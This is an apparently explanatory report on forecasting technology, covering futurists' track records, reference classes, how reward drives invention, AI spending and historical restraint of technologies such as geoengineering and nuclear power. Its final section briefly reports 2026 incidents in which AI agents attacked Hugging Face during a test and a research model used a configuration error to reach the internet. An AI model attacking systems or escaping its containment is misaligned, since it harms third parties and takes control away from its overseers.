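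| Writer | Right | Wrong | Ambiguous or near miss | Hit rate without ambiguous | Hit rate if ambiguous count as misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 35% |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 40% |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 28% |

In one of his failed predictions, from 1960, Clarke imagined factories that would use cheap fusion power to extract metals from the sea, perhaps before the century ended. Asimov correctly predicted in 1964 that by 2014 only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars.

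Karnofsky thinks these records are respectable given how casually the three writers made their predictions. Arb's own report, *Scoring the Big 3's predictive performance* (Leech 2022), concludes that they "weren't great, but weren't terrible either". Karnofsky argues that people who make interesting long-range forecasts often get 40–50% of them right, and that their real fault is claiming to be nearly certain.

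But a hit rate means little unless we know how hard the predictions were. The economist Bryan Caplan has won all 23 of his settled bets, mostly by betting against people who expected something dramatic. Arb's scorers therefore graded difficulty on a five-point scale. Clarke did better on the hard predictions (58%) than overall (47%), the reverse of what we would expect, but the scorers marked only 24 hard predictions right or wrong. The scale may also have skewed the result, because Arb described its top grade as "prescient", a word normally used only for predictions that came true.

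The software engineer Dan Luu judged a different group to be much less accurate. He took the names from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists and graded their predictions as written, counting near misses as wrong. The physicist Michio Kaku got about 3% right in the part of his 1997 book that Luu read, and the business writer Patrick Dixon got 8 out of 79, or 10%. Luu graded the inventor Ray Kurzweil on the same list that Kurzweil's business partner had cited as proof of 86% accuracy, and found 4 right out of 59, or 7%.

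Two other assessments of Kurzweil's predictions, both organised by Stuart Armstrong on LessWrong, had results in between. Volunteers gave Kurzweil's 1999 predictions about 2009 about as many favourable ratings as unfavourable. Volunteers rated his predictions for 2019 much lower. Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* reports that 12% of the ratings were "true", 12% "weakly true", 10% undecided, 15% "weakly false" and 52% "false".

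Luu fairly objects that these percentages count votes rather than predictions, and that the volunteers chose which questions to answer. When he averaged the votes on each prediction, only 3 out of 105 came out closest to "true". But averaging also helps Kurzweil, because 32 predictions, about 30%, came out closest to "false", compared with 52% of the votes. Averages of mixed votes tend toward the middle, so neither method gives a clear count of how many predictions came true.

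Scorers also disagree about what counts as one prediction. In the discussion under *Assessing Kurzweil*, one reader noted that Kurzweil and Armstrong had divided the same text at different places. If a sentence contains three claims and two come true, a scorer can record two hits and a miss, or a single miss. Another reader pointed out that misunderstandings hurt the forecaster, because most misreadings of a sentence are false. Vague wording can also help the forecaster. Luu complains that Arb marked as right a claim that something "may well" happen, which no event could have contradicted.

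Even so, Luu accepts that the three science-fiction writers would score well above his futurists if near misses counted against them. His results differ from Karnofsky's partly because they studied different people and partly because they scored with different strictness. Both also had reasons to look for what they found, since Karnofsky was defending his own forecasts that AI might transform the world this century and Luu was looking for methods to distrust.

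Luu's explanation for the failures matters more to outside-view forecasting than his percentages do. He found that the futurists applied one or two big ideas, such as exponential growth, to fields they barely understood. The forecasters with better records knew their subjects in detail. One was the programmer Steve Yegge, who got about half of his predictions right. This suggests that forecasters lose some accuracy when they set the details aside. But Luu admits that he picked the better forecasters from memory, and Yegge was mostly predicting software five to ten years ahead, where an insider's knowledge has less time to go out of date.

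### Which class AI belongs to

The gap between electronics and other fields is one reason people disagree about AI. Forecasters who compare AI with computing will expect fast progress, while those who compare it with fusion, because researchers have pursued both since the 1950s, will expect delay. Others have proposed much larger reference classes.

In debates on the blog Overcoming Bias in 2008, the economist Robin Hanson compared advanced AI with the arrival of farming and of industry. He estimated that the human economy doubled about every 225,000 years among hunter-gatherers, every 900 years under farming and every 15 years under industry. Growth sped up about 250-fold with farming and then 60-fold with industry. If AI sped up growth by a similar factor, the economy would double every few weeks or months. Hanson's reference class has only two members. It concerns how fast the economy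 would grow after such a shift, so forecasting whether anyone will build the AI requires a different class.

Another writer on LessWrong classed predictions of world-changing AI with other beliefs that a new world is coming, such as religious prophecies and utopian politics, and noted that none had come true. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter*, replied that people use such appeals to declare "argument stops here!". He accepts that ending an argument can be justified, for instance when replicated experiments have settled the matter. But classing AI with prophecies settles nothing if the other side can class it with technologies or economic shifts. The two sides then have to discuss which resemblances matter, which requires looking at how AI works.

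His complaint is strongest when the past cases differ from the new one in ways that could change the outcome. The honours students in Buehler's study were all doing much the same task, so you could expect the next thesis to be late without a theory of thesis writing. AI, however, has engineers, budgets and working prototypes, which past prophecies lacked. But weak reference classes don't make the inside view more reliable. Someone who rejects every class still has only his own account of how AI will develop, which may be wrong in ways he can't see.

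In *Taboo “Outside View”*, published by the Center on Long-Term Risk, Daniel Kokotajlo goes further and proposes that people stop using the term. He begins with someone who told him that because nobody has ever seen AI rapidly surpass humans, any attempt to understand it must use the outside view. Kokotajlo thinks this is backwards, because the method works best when there are many past cases to count.

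Kokotajlo also found that people had stretched the term "outside view" to cover extending a trend, deferring to experts, averaging several methods, and doubting an idea because it sounds like science fiction. He guesses that only about a fifth of uses involved a reference class. He worries that people give these other methods credit for the success of reference classes in forecasting research. For example, someone who doubles an estimate because they think projects usually run late has not looked up how late they usually run. Kokotajlo wants people to name the method they are using, and to use "reference class" only for larger samples with close similarities and "analogy" for anything looser. He cites the four classes that the researcher Tom Davidson compiled for human-level AI as a good example of using reference classes.

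One can accept nearly all of this and still use the term "outside view", as long as it always means a forecast based on counting past cases. Under that definition, Hanson's comparison and the claim that "AI is the next fusion" are analogies rather than outside views.

### Reporting several classes

Since no reference class is obviously right for AI or for most new technologies, a forecaster should use several and report how far apart their estimates are. As an invented example, suppose she wants to estimate the chance that a well-funded but unbuilt technology arrives within 30 years. Large government research programmes might give 20%, innovations that experts of the time called very likely 45%, and computing projects 80%. A spread that wide would not be surprising, given how much the scored forecasts varied by field.

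It is better for her to report 20% to 80%, and explain which features would move the estimate up or down, than to average the figures and announce 48%. Readers given only the average would not learn that the answer depends mostly on whether the technology resembles a computing project. If she needs a single number for a decision, she can weight the classes and publish the weights, so that a reader who disagrees can change them. She would base the weights on the details of the case, so this is where the inside view enters the forecast.

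The rate for each class is also uncertain. Three successes in six cases give a rate of 50%, but a true rate anywhere from about 15% to 85% could plausibly produce that result. Classes may also overlap. If fusion appears in two of them, their rates agree partly because both include the same case. A forecaster who can keep adding classes can stretch the range in whichever direction she likes, so she should fix the set of classes and the entry rule for each before she calculates any rates.

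## Judging how much progress reward and effort will buy

After choosing past cases, a forecaster has to judge whether the new technology will attract as much money and work as they did, and how much progress these will produce. Technologies that improved quickly usually had large markets and many engineers, which suggests that reward drives progress, but progress could also attract the money and engineers. When a technology starts to work well, customers buy more of it and investors fund more engineers, so spending would rise alongside progress even if it did nothing to speed progress up.

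To find out which causes which, economists look for events that changed the reward for an invention without changing how hard it was to invent. Examples include aging populations, cuts in supply by oil producers, and wars, none of which depends on what inventors have recently achieved.

### Drugs for an ageing generation

Acemoglu and Linn (2004), in *Market Size in Innovation*, used the American baby boom to study how market size affects drug innovation. As the baby boomers reached middle age, the market for drugs that middle-aged people take grew relative to the market for drugs that young people take. They sorted prescription drugs into 33 categories and estimated a potential market for each in every five-year period from 1970 to 2000. They took the share of income that each age group spent on a category in surveys from the late 1990s, multiplied it by the group's total income in the period,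 and added up the groups. Because they held the spending shares fixed, a category's potential market could not grow just because someone invented a better drug.

When the potential market for a category of drugs grew by 1%, the number of new non-generic drugs approved in it rose by about 4%. But in a survey of doctors, actual use of a category also rose by about 4% for every 1% rise in its potential market, so the number of new drugs grew roughly in proportion to use. The ratio of these two percentage changes, which economists call an elasticity, was about one.

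But companies may only have moved their research from one disease to another. Acemoglu and Linn compared drug categories within the same period, so their main estimate measures how companies divided their research, not how much they did in total. When they removed the adjustment for each period, the 4% fell to 0.22%, although they warn that other changes over time explain part of the difference.

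In *Market Size and Pharmaceutical Innovation*, Dubois, De Mouzon and colleagues estimated that the elasticity of new drugs to market size is about 0.25, much lower than Acemoglu and Linn's main estimate. Doubling a market would then bring only 19% more new drugs, compared with twice as many if the elasticity were one.

Larger markets may also do little for the science behind new drugs. In *Market Size and Research*, Byrski, Gaessler and Higgins (2021) studied Medicare Part D, the US programme that began subsidising older people's prescriptions in 2006. They found that the larger markets had no causal effect on biomedical research in the following decade. This matters for cases like the HIV vaccine, where a lack of knowledge held researchers back more than a lack of customers.

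A forecaster can't use any of these estimates to work out how much money it takes to solve a hard problem. Acemoglu and Linn compared each category with itself over time, which removes any lasting difference in how hard the diseases are to treat. That makes the comparison fair, but it also leaves out the difficulty, which is what a forecaster most needs to know about a technology that nobody has built.

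### Energy prices and patents

In *Induced Innovation and Energy Prices*, Popp (2002) studied American patents from 1970 to 1994, when oil prices rose steeply and then fell. Higher energy prices make devices that save energy more valuable, but inventors also need earlier discoveries to build on. Popp measured the usefulness of those discoveries by how often later patents cited them, and found that both energy prices and existing knowledge had strong positive effects on invention. His long-run elasticity was about 0.35, so a 10% rise in energy prices would eventually raise the share of patents related to energy by about 3.5%. More than half of the effect came within five years.

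A patent shows that somebody had an idea worth protecting, but many patented devices never save any energy. Popp measured energy patents as a share of all patents, so the extra energy inventions may have replaced other inventions. Air conditioners are an example of this kind of trade-off. In a study that Acemoglu and Linn describe, Newell, Jaffe and Stavins found that the typical model sold at Sears became much cheaper between 1960 and 1980 but hardly more efficient. Over the next ten years, it became much more efficient while its cost barely changed. Engineers made progress in both periods, and high energy prices seem to have changed what they worked on.

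Fields also take time to gain new people. Dugoua and Gerarden, in *Induced Innovation, Inventors, and the Energy Transition*, found that when natural gas prices rose, most of the additional clean-energy inventions came from people who already worked on clean energy. A forecaster who expects a sudden rise in reward to bring quick results should check how many trained people the field already has.

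### Cotton machines during the American Civil War

The most sudden change in reward came in 1861, when the Union Navy blockaded the Southern ports and British mills had to use much more Indian cotton. The year before, the mills had bought 77% of their cotton from the United States and 17% from India. Indian cotton arrived full of dirt, and its small seeds clung to the fibres, so machines designed for American cotton handled it badly.

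In *Necessity is the Mother of Invention*, Hanlon (2014) counted British patents for three kinds of machine that could solve these problems: gins, which remove seeds; openers and scutchers, which loosen and clean the fibres; and carding machines that remove dirt. Before the war, inventors filed about 5 such patents for every 100 on other machines for preparing and spinning cotton. During the war they filed more than 15 per 100, and by 1867 the figure had fallen back to 6. After adjusting for differences between machine types and periods, Hanlon found that patents for the three kinds roughly tripled during the war relative to the others.

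The machines also seem to have worked. Hanlon estimated that mills wasted about 22% of their Indian cotton by weight in 1862 and between 15.5% and 17.9% by 1866–68, a reduction of 19–30%. Dobson & Barlow, a large machine maker that had sold no gins before the war, went through four designs in about four years.

Hanlon's comparison rests on only three of 22 kinds of machine, so a coincidence in one or two of them could have a large effect. Under his most cautious test, a difference this large would appear slightly less than 5% of the time if the war had no effect. The result is weaker for patents that their owners later paid to renew, which are probably more valuable. The inventors also had a fairly easy task, because they were adapting existing machines to a slightly different plant.

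### Wartime production and cost

A government can also create demand by placing large orders. In peacetime it is hard to tell whether rising production makes a product cheaper or a falling price makes people buy more. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020), in *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?*, studied American military production in the Second World War, when orders depended mainly on what the armed forces needed. Production of many items also rose and then fell before the war ended, which helps to separate the effect of experience from that of time passing. Ford's output of one armoured car peaked at 400 a month in September 1943 and dropped sharply afterwards, but the labour needed per car kept falling.

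Lafond and colleagues assembled data on labour productivity for aircraft, ships and vehicles, on unit costs for more than 500 products, and on contract prices. They divided the fall in costs between experience, measured by total units made so far, and a steady time trend that would have continued without any extra production. The time trend accounted for 33% of the fall in the labour data, 60% in the unit costs and 54% in the contract prices. In the labour data, each doubling of total output cut the work per unit by about 14%, on top of the time trend. The published version, *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?* (2022), attributes roughly similar shares to experience and to outside progress.

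Lafond and colleagues had no monthly figures for research on each product, so "experience" may include research that companies did during production. The effect also varied widely between products. The factories were mostly making fixed designs, so the results concern how orders make an existing product cheaper. They don't apply to a machine that doesn't work yet, because nobody can place a large order for it.

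Together, the four studies are good evidence that reward causes invention, and that inventors can respond within a few years when they know roughly what to do. They are much weaker evidence about technologies such as fusion, where people spent decades without knowing which design would work. A forecaster who expects the reward for a technology to double should usually expect less than twice as much progress, and should ask which other work will lose people as a result.

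### Enthusiasts who start before there is a market

Some people work on a technology for its own sake, before it makes money or after the funding has gone. A forecaster who looked only at markets would miss these enthusiasts, who have sometimes done the hardest early work.

Flying machines had almost no market in the 1890s. Otto Lilienthal, a German engineer who owned a small factory, made about 2,000 glides and published his measurements before a crash killed him in 1896. Lawrence Hargrave invented the box kite in Australia and refused to patent it. Octave Chanute, a retired American railway engineer, wrote to experimenters in many countries and collected their results in *Progress in Flying Machines* (1894). When Wilbur Wright wrote to the Smithsonian Institution in 1899 asking for information on flight, its staff sent him pamphlets and a reading list that included Chanute's book.

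The Wright brothers could start from other people's successes and mistakes. When their 1901 glider produced much less lift than they had calculated from published figures, they built a small wind tunnel and made their own measurements. They paid for everything with the profits from their bicycle shop, and later estimated that getting into the air had cost them less than $1,000. Samuel Langley, the head of the Smithsonian, had $50,000 from the War Department, but his aircraft fell into the Potomac River for the second time nine days before the Wrights flew.

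The Wrights' longest flight that day lasted 59 seconds. Turning their aircraft into a useful machine took much more money, and by then they had stopped sharing their results and applied for a patent. The US Army ordered its first aeroplane in 1908, for $25,000. American factories built 49 aircraft in 1914 and about 14,000 in 1918, when the government was paying for a war. In 1919 John Alcock and Arthur Brown made the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic in a converted bomber, which depended on engines and factories that no group of amateurs could have paid for.

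Through two slumps in AI funding, researchers kept working on neural networks, programs that learn by adjusting the strengths of many simple connections. The British and American governments cut their support in the 1970s after early promises failed. Another slump began in the late 1980s, when companies lost interest in expert systems, which followed rules written by people. Neural networks were out of favour for much of this time even among AI researchers, partly because Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert had shown in 1969 how little the simplest ones could do.

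Geoffrey Hinton began working on neural networks as a doctoral student in 1972. In 1986 he, David Rumelhart and Ronald Williams popularised backpropagation, a method for working out how much each connection contributed to an error. Yann LeCun then used it at Bell Labs to read handwritten digits, and banks were reading cheques with such networks by the late 1990s. These researchers were enthusiasts, but universities and companies paid their salaries, and from 2004 a Canadian research institute, CIFAR, gave Hinton's group a modest grant.

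They still lacked data and computing power. In 2012, Hinton and two of his students, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, entered a neural network in a contest to label photographs. The right label was missing from its five best guesses for 15.3% of the pictures, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up. Their basic method dated from the 1980s, but they trained the network with more than a million pictures that another team had paid online workers to label. They ran it on two graphics cards, which Nvidia had developed mainly with money from video games. Ten years later, OpenAI trained GPT-4 with more computation than any university department could have afforded, about 40 million times as much as Hinton's team had used, according to estimates by the research group Epoch AI.

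These two groups are famous because they succeeded, so they don't show that enthusiasts usually succeed. Douglas Lenat began the Cyc project in 1984 to give computers common sense by writing down millions of facts and rules. He worked on it until he died in 2023, and it never came close to human-level AI. Persistence like his makes it more likely that somebody will keep trying, but it is little help in predicting whether the attempt will work.

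A forecaster can better estimate what enthusiasts will contribute by asking what a useful experiment costs. The Wrights could build a glider, crash it and build another. Fusion enthusiasts cannot build a reactor the size of ITER themselves, so much of the work stops when governments cut the budget.

### Counting the researchers behind a trend

Even when money and work clearly produce progress, the same amount may produce less each year. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) measured "research productivity" in several fields by dividing the rate of progress by the number of researchers. They calculated the number of researchers by dividing research spending by the wage of a highly skilled worker, so that higher pay would not count as more effort.

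Their best-known example is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles about every two years. From 1971 to 2014, that number grew at close to 35% a year, compounded continuously, while the research effort grew 18-fold. Each unit of effort therefore produced about one-eighteenth as much growth in 2014 as in 1971, a fall in research productivity of about 94%.

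The same figures give a rough idea of what would have happened with a constant number of researchers. Research effort rose 18-fold over the 43 years, which contained about 21 doublings, so each doubling needed about 14% more researchers than the one before to stay on schedule. If, with a fixed workforce, each doubling had instead taken 14% longer than the one before, the first would have taken two years, the second about two years and three months, and the tenth almost seven years. By 2014 the industry would have completed about ten doublings instead of 21, and chips would have had about a thousand times as many transistors as in 1971, rather than about two million times as many.

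Someone who extended Moore's law in 1971 was therefore also implicitly predicting that the research workforce would grow by almost 7% a year for decades. The prediction came true because chip companies kept earning enough to pay the additional researchers. But a chart of transistor counts would not have shown that the trend depended on those earnings.

Bloom and colleagues found the same pattern in farming and medicine. For the American economy as a whole, they estimated that research effort has to double about every 13 years to keep growth constant. They can't say exactly why, but later ideas may be harder to find, or more researchers may duplicate each other's work. Chip companies also spent part of their research money on making chips faster and more energy-efficient, which transistor counts don't measure, so the true fall in research productivity may be smaller. In each case, a forecaster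 needs to know how fast the effort grew while the trend was holding and whether it can keep growing.

### How long AI spending can keep growing

Few technologies have attracted money as fast as AI is attracting it now. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft spent about $410 billion on buildings and equipment in 2025 and planned to spend about $725 billion in 2026, 77% more (Tom's Hardware, 2026, *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*). Amazon and Alphabet have since raised their plans. The totals include warehouses and ordinary cloud computing, but data centres for AI account for most of the increase.

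Revenue is growing quickly too. OpenAI's annualized revenue rose from $6 billion in 2024 to more than $20 billion in 2025, according to *OpenAI's ARR reached over $20 billion in 2025, CFO says* (Sherwood News, 2026). By August 2026 it had passed $40 billion, according to *ChatGPT maker OpenAI's revenue run rate tops US$40 billion ahead of IPO* (The Business Times, 2026). *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (Reuters, 2026) puts the same measure at more than $65 billion for Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, but relies on a single unnamed source.

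Nobody has a reliable count of AI researchers, but paper submissions to NeurIPS, one of the field's main conferences, are a rough guide. They rose from 3,240 in 2017 to 21,575 in 2025, or about 27% a year. The number of researchers has probably grown more slowly, because many people now submit several papers and AI tools have made papers quicker to write.

Growth in capital spending has to slow from 77% a year within a few years, even if spending itself never falls. At that rate, the four companies would spend about $1.3 trillion in 2027 and $2.3 trillion in 2028, but their combined revenue in 2025 was only about $1.6 trillion. They can borrow for a while, probably for as long as AI revenue keeps rising steeply. Even if spending stayed at $725 billion a year, customers would eventually have to pay at least that much each year for what the data centres produce, plus enough to cover electricity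 and staff. OpenAI and Anthropic together take in about a seventh of $725 billion, although the four companies also earn money from AI in their own products.

The supply of researchers is also limited, because training one takes years, and higher pay in the meantime mostly moves people between employers. AI systems that can do research may remove part of this limit, but they would need computing power, so progress would depend even more on spending.

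The more that past progress came from growth in spending, the more progress will slow when spending stops growing. As an invented example, suppose that each year developers' budgets for training AI grow 1.8-fold, chips deliver 1.4 times as much computation per dollar, and better methods get three times as much out of each computation. Multiplied together, these give a 7.6-fold gain each year, so a 1,000-fold gain takes about 3.4 years. If budgets stop growing and nothing else changes, the yearly gain falls to 4.2-fold and the same progress takes 4.8 years.

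But better methods also cost money, because researchers find them by running many experiments. If frozen budgets also cut the yearly gain from methods from threefold to 1.5-fold, the 1,000-fold gain takes 9.3 years. The freeze would then delay it by about six years instead of a year and a half, so a forecaster needs to know how much progress in methods depends on growing budgets.

If spending fell sharply, enthusiasts would probably keep working, as they did in the earlier slumps. They could do more than Hinton's group could in the 1990s, because chips are far cheaper and some companies publish their trained models for anyone to use. But they could not afford to train the next generation of the largest models, so progress would slow most in the fields where it depends on model size.

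A forecaster can show this dependence by giving one probability if spending keeps growing and another if it levels off. Suppose she thinks AI has a 60% chance of reaching some level by 2035 if spending keeps growing for five more years, and a 35% chance if it levels off sooner. If she gives continued growth a 40% chance, her overall forecast is 0.4 × 60% + 0.6 × 35%, or 45%. When the companies announce their next budgets, she can update the 40% and keep the 60% and 35% estimates.

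## Checking whether the effort could be stopped

Governments, professions and companies sometimes hold back a technology that would be profitable. So a forecaster who has estimated the reward and the effort also needs to estimate how likely someone is to block the work, and roughly how long the block would last.

The *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, run by the research group AI Impacts, studies cases in which somebody could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but held back because of harms to others. It excludes technologies that people dropped because the technologies were unprofitable, such as supersonic airliners. In 2023 Jeffrey Heninger published three case studies for the project, on geoengineering, nuclear power and trials that deliberately infect volunteers.

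### Geoengineering

The best-known proposal for cooling the planet is to spray fine particles into the stratosphere, where they would reflect some sunlight. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023) puts the direct cost at $1–10 billion a year and the worldwide benefit at $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century. A large country acting alone would gain much less, around $10 billion a year.

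Scientists proposed the idea in 1974, but for three decades an informal taboo kept nearly all of them from publishing on it. They published one or two papers a year until the atmospheric chemist Paul Crutzen broke the taboo in 2006, and more than 50 a year by 2009. But nobody has used the method, and two teams that have planned outdoor experiments since 2010 failed to carry them out. Most climate scientists oppose such work, so governments rarely fund it, and environmental groups campaign against each proposed experiment. Governments won't use a method that nobody has tested outdoors, and opponents resist the tests partly because nobody has shown the method to be safe.

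This restraint has lasted about fifty years but may be weakening. In 2025 ARIA, a British government research agency, committed about £57 million to research on cooling the climate, including small outdoor experiments. The case also depends on AI Impacts' judgement that the risks of geoengineering are much smaller than those of climate change. Someone who fears that geoengineering would shift rainfall, or that the world could never safely stop it, would say that governments have been sensibly cautious.

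### Nuclear power

The nuclear study, also titled *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023), compares several countries. In the United States, local protesters stopped a plant at Bodega Bay in California in 1964, and their movement grew into national organisations. These never won a ban, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission kept tightening its safety rules, sometimes while a plant was under construction. Reactors begun in the late 1970s took 2.4 times as long to build as those begun in the 1960s and cost nine times as much. The only reactors started after 1978 that the country has completed are two in Georgia, begun in 2013.

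AI Impacts estimates that under better rules nuclear electricity could cost $20 per megawatt-hour less than electricity from coal. Moving a fifth of American electricity, about 800 million megawatt-hours a year, from coal to nuclear would save $16 billion a year and prevent about 20,000 deaths from air pollution. But replacing natural gas instead would save almost no money and prevent only about 2,000 deaths, and gas has replaced much of the country's coal since 2010. So the United States may be giving up much less than the comparison with coal suggests.

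Germany and Italy gave up nuclear power by political decision. After the Fukushima accident in Japan in 2011, Angela Merkel's government decided to close Germany's plants, and the last ones shut in 2023. AI Impacts cites an estimate that closing half of them added $3.4 billion a year in operating costs and climate damage, caused 1,100 deaths a year, and saved $0.2 billion in waste and accident risk. Italians voted against nuclear power in 1987, after Chernobyl, and Italy had closed all four of its plants by 1990. In 2011, 94% of voters rejected a plan to build new ones. France, meanwhile, gets about 70% of its electricity from nuclear plants.

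Restrictions on building nuclear plants also slowed the technology's development. In the 1950s and 1960s, each doubling of total nuclear capacity cut the cost of a new plant by a roughly constant fraction, as usually happens when manufacturers gain experience. After about 1970, protests and stricter rules made each plant more expensive, so power companies ordered fewer. Engineers had fewer chances to repeat a design or try a new one, so costs did not fall as they otherwise might have, and power companies had even less reason to order.

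Suppose each doubling cuts costs by 20%. After five doublings, a plant costs 33% of the original price. If the industry stalls after one doubling, a plant still costs 80%. That is about 2.4 times the cost after five doublings, before adding the cost of new rules.

Lost experience is probably only part of the explanation. Construction costs rose after 1970 in most of the countries that AI Impacts compares, though not in South Korea. They rose even in France, which kept building. Still, a forecaster should expect that limiting a technology's use will also slow its improvement, especially if engineers learn mainly by building it.

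### Human challenge trials

In a human challenge trial, researchers deliberately expose volunteers to a disease instead of waiting to see who catches it, as they would in an ordinary vaccine trial. This takes fewer people and only about two months. Since 1974, American law has required researchers to get approval for research on people from ethics committees called institutional review boards. Congress created them after scandals such as the Tuskegee study, in which doctors left men's syphilis untreated. Boards get the blame for approving harmful trials, but little credit and none of the profit for approving useful ones.

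These committees have made challenge trials rare without ending them. When COVID-19 arrived, 38,000 people volunteered for one, but the first took place only after regulators had approved several vaccines. AI Impacts' *Vaccine challenge trials* (2023) estimates that earlier trials could have brought vaccines forward by two months, saving $0.8–1.8 trillion and about 100,000 lives in the United States alone. Its second method gives an estimate of 20,000 lives. Prindle Institute's *Medical Challenge Trials* cites a study that estimated a gain of one to eight months and 720,000 to 5.76 million years of life.

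The two-month estimate assumes that researchers could have finished preparing by July 2020. But AI Impacts reports that preparation usually takes at least 12–18 months, with a minimum of about eight. Chinese scientists published the virus's genome in January 2020, so eight months of preparation and a two-month trial would have ended in November, when Pfizer and Moderna announced results from their ordinary trials. To gain much time, researchers would have had to prepare for such an outbreak beforehand or skip most of the preparation, at greater risk to the volunteers.

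### Who could have kept the gain

AI Impacts' main doubt about its own cases in *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* is that the people who held back might not have gained much by going ahead. It says it is unclear whether they stood to gain closer to $10 billion or $1 trillion. A country that cooled the planet would pay the full cost and share the benefit with everyone else. A power company that replaced coal would save some money, but it couldn't charge people for cleaner air.

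Heninger, writing for AI Impacts, thought Pfizer or Moderna could probably have made billions more by selling their vaccines two months earlier. The AI Impacts overview questions this because demand was not changing that quickly, so the companies might have sold about the same number of doses. If nobody could have kept much of the gain, these cases mainly show that people neglect benefits that go to the public, which is less surprising than companies passing up large profits.

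Two of the three technologies also exist. Hundreds of nuclear reactors are running, and researchers carried out at least 60 challenge trials between 1970 and 2018. Resistance changed how widely and how quickly people used them. Of the three, only geoengineering is possible and wanted but has not been deployed. AI Impacts chose cases where restraint worked, so we can't use them to estimate how often it works.

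### Grace's argument and the replies to it

Katja Grace, who runs AI Impacts, disputes the assumption that nobody can slow AI down. In her essay *Let's Think About Slowing Down AI* (2022), she lists many technologies that people have restricted or avoided, including human cloning, fracking and some medical research, and argues that slowing a technology out of caution is common. In an interview about AI's goals, Hear This Idea's *Katja Grace on Slowing Down AI*, she complains that people notice one pressure and assume it will decide the outcome, without comparing it with others. The same objection applies to forecasts based only on incentives.

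The legal scholar Matthijs Maas suggests that restraint may be more common than it looks, because people remember failed attempts to control weapons better than weapons that nobody built. In *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), he counts roughly 31–38 nuclear weapons programmes that states started or considered, most of which ended without a bomb.

One reply is that restraint is usually local. Italy's refusal did not stop France, and China and India are building many reactors. Matthew Barnett, later a co-founder of Mechanize, argued that even a worldwide ban on AI would eventually fail without something like a global police state. Heninger answers in *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* (2023) that innovation depends on a few clusters of skilled people and investors, which don't simply move abroad when regulators crush them. He points out that countries building reactors today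 still use pre-1970 design types. If he is right, one leading country can slow a technology everywhere, though other countries can still copy what already works.

Restraint can also be temporary. A single prominent scientist broke the taboo on geoengineering papers. In the United States, nuclear power is attracting interest again, and AI Now Institute's *Reject the Expansion of the Nuclear Industry* objects that the revival almost exclusively serves AI companies' demand for electricity. These companies are rich and would benefit directly. But Heninger notes that many of the past global pauses lasted about fifty years, and a pause that long would make a forecast for 2050 wrong.

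The most serious objection is that restraint holds mainly where rivals gain little by continuing. *Close the Gates to an Inhuman Future* (Aguirre, 2024) cites human cloning and genetic changes to future generations as technologies that humanity has declined to pursue, and argues that it could also decline to pursue superhuman AI. But as Mechanize's founders noted, the benefits of cloning would come too slowly to give a country a quick edge over its rivals. When the stakes seemed higher, the Soviet Union signed the treaty against biological weapons and secretly kept developing them. Dafoe described this competition, and it makes most of the successful cases of restraint weak evidence about AI.

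### Four checks, applied to AI

A forecaster can turn these cases into four questions about any new technology.

| Check | Geoengineering | Nuclear power | Challenge trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who keeps the gain? | Mostly the whole world | Power companies in part, the public in part | Mostly patients, perhaps vaccine makers |
| Can outsiders see the work? | Yes, at full scale | Yes, for years during construction | Yes, researchers must seek approval |
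| Do a few bodies control it? | Climate scientists and their funders | National regulators | Ethics boards and drug regulators |
| Would rivals continue? | Nobody has started | Yes, in several countries | Few tried |

AI companies expect to keep much of the gain from their work, or they would not plan to spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on data centres. They can also sell each model along the way. Maas associates past restraint with projects that, unlike AI, had no profitable uses until they were finished.

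The largest data centres are easy to see, and Heninger notes that at several stages of the chip supply chain, only one or a few companies can do the most advanced work. But inspectors might struggle to tell a data centre that is training an AI from one that is updating a search engine. AI has no equivalent of an ethics board that must approve each experiment, although *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* (Siegler, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the White House was planning to vet the most advanced models before their wide release. If one company stopped, its rivals would very probably continue, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

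Three of the four answers therefore make a long halt look unlikely, and visibility is mixed. The events of 2026 offer a first test.

### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI paused some training twice. In July, its AI agents had attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test. In August, OpenAI announced that it had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that smaller runs then resumed while the largest planned run stayed on hold. OpenAI restarted the largest run on 28 August, according to its post *Path to Astra* (2026). Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that other research and product work continued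 throughout.

In September, an OpenAI research model used a configuration error to get onto the internet, and the company paused training of its most capable models. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that training restarted on 1 October. By OpenAI's count, that was 11 days after the pause began, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*. Both times, OpenAI stopped to repair its security and resumed after making changes.

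Meanwhile, people inside the industry were asking for a broader slowdown. AI company employees signed a letter called *Pacing the Frontier*, and on 12 September Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed with him. President Trump did not, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution* (2026). Jensen Huang, who runs the chip maker Nvidia, also disagreed. His company would get fewer orders if there were fewer new models. A joint slowdown might break competition law, as UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展* points out, so the companies may need the government's permission to coordinate.

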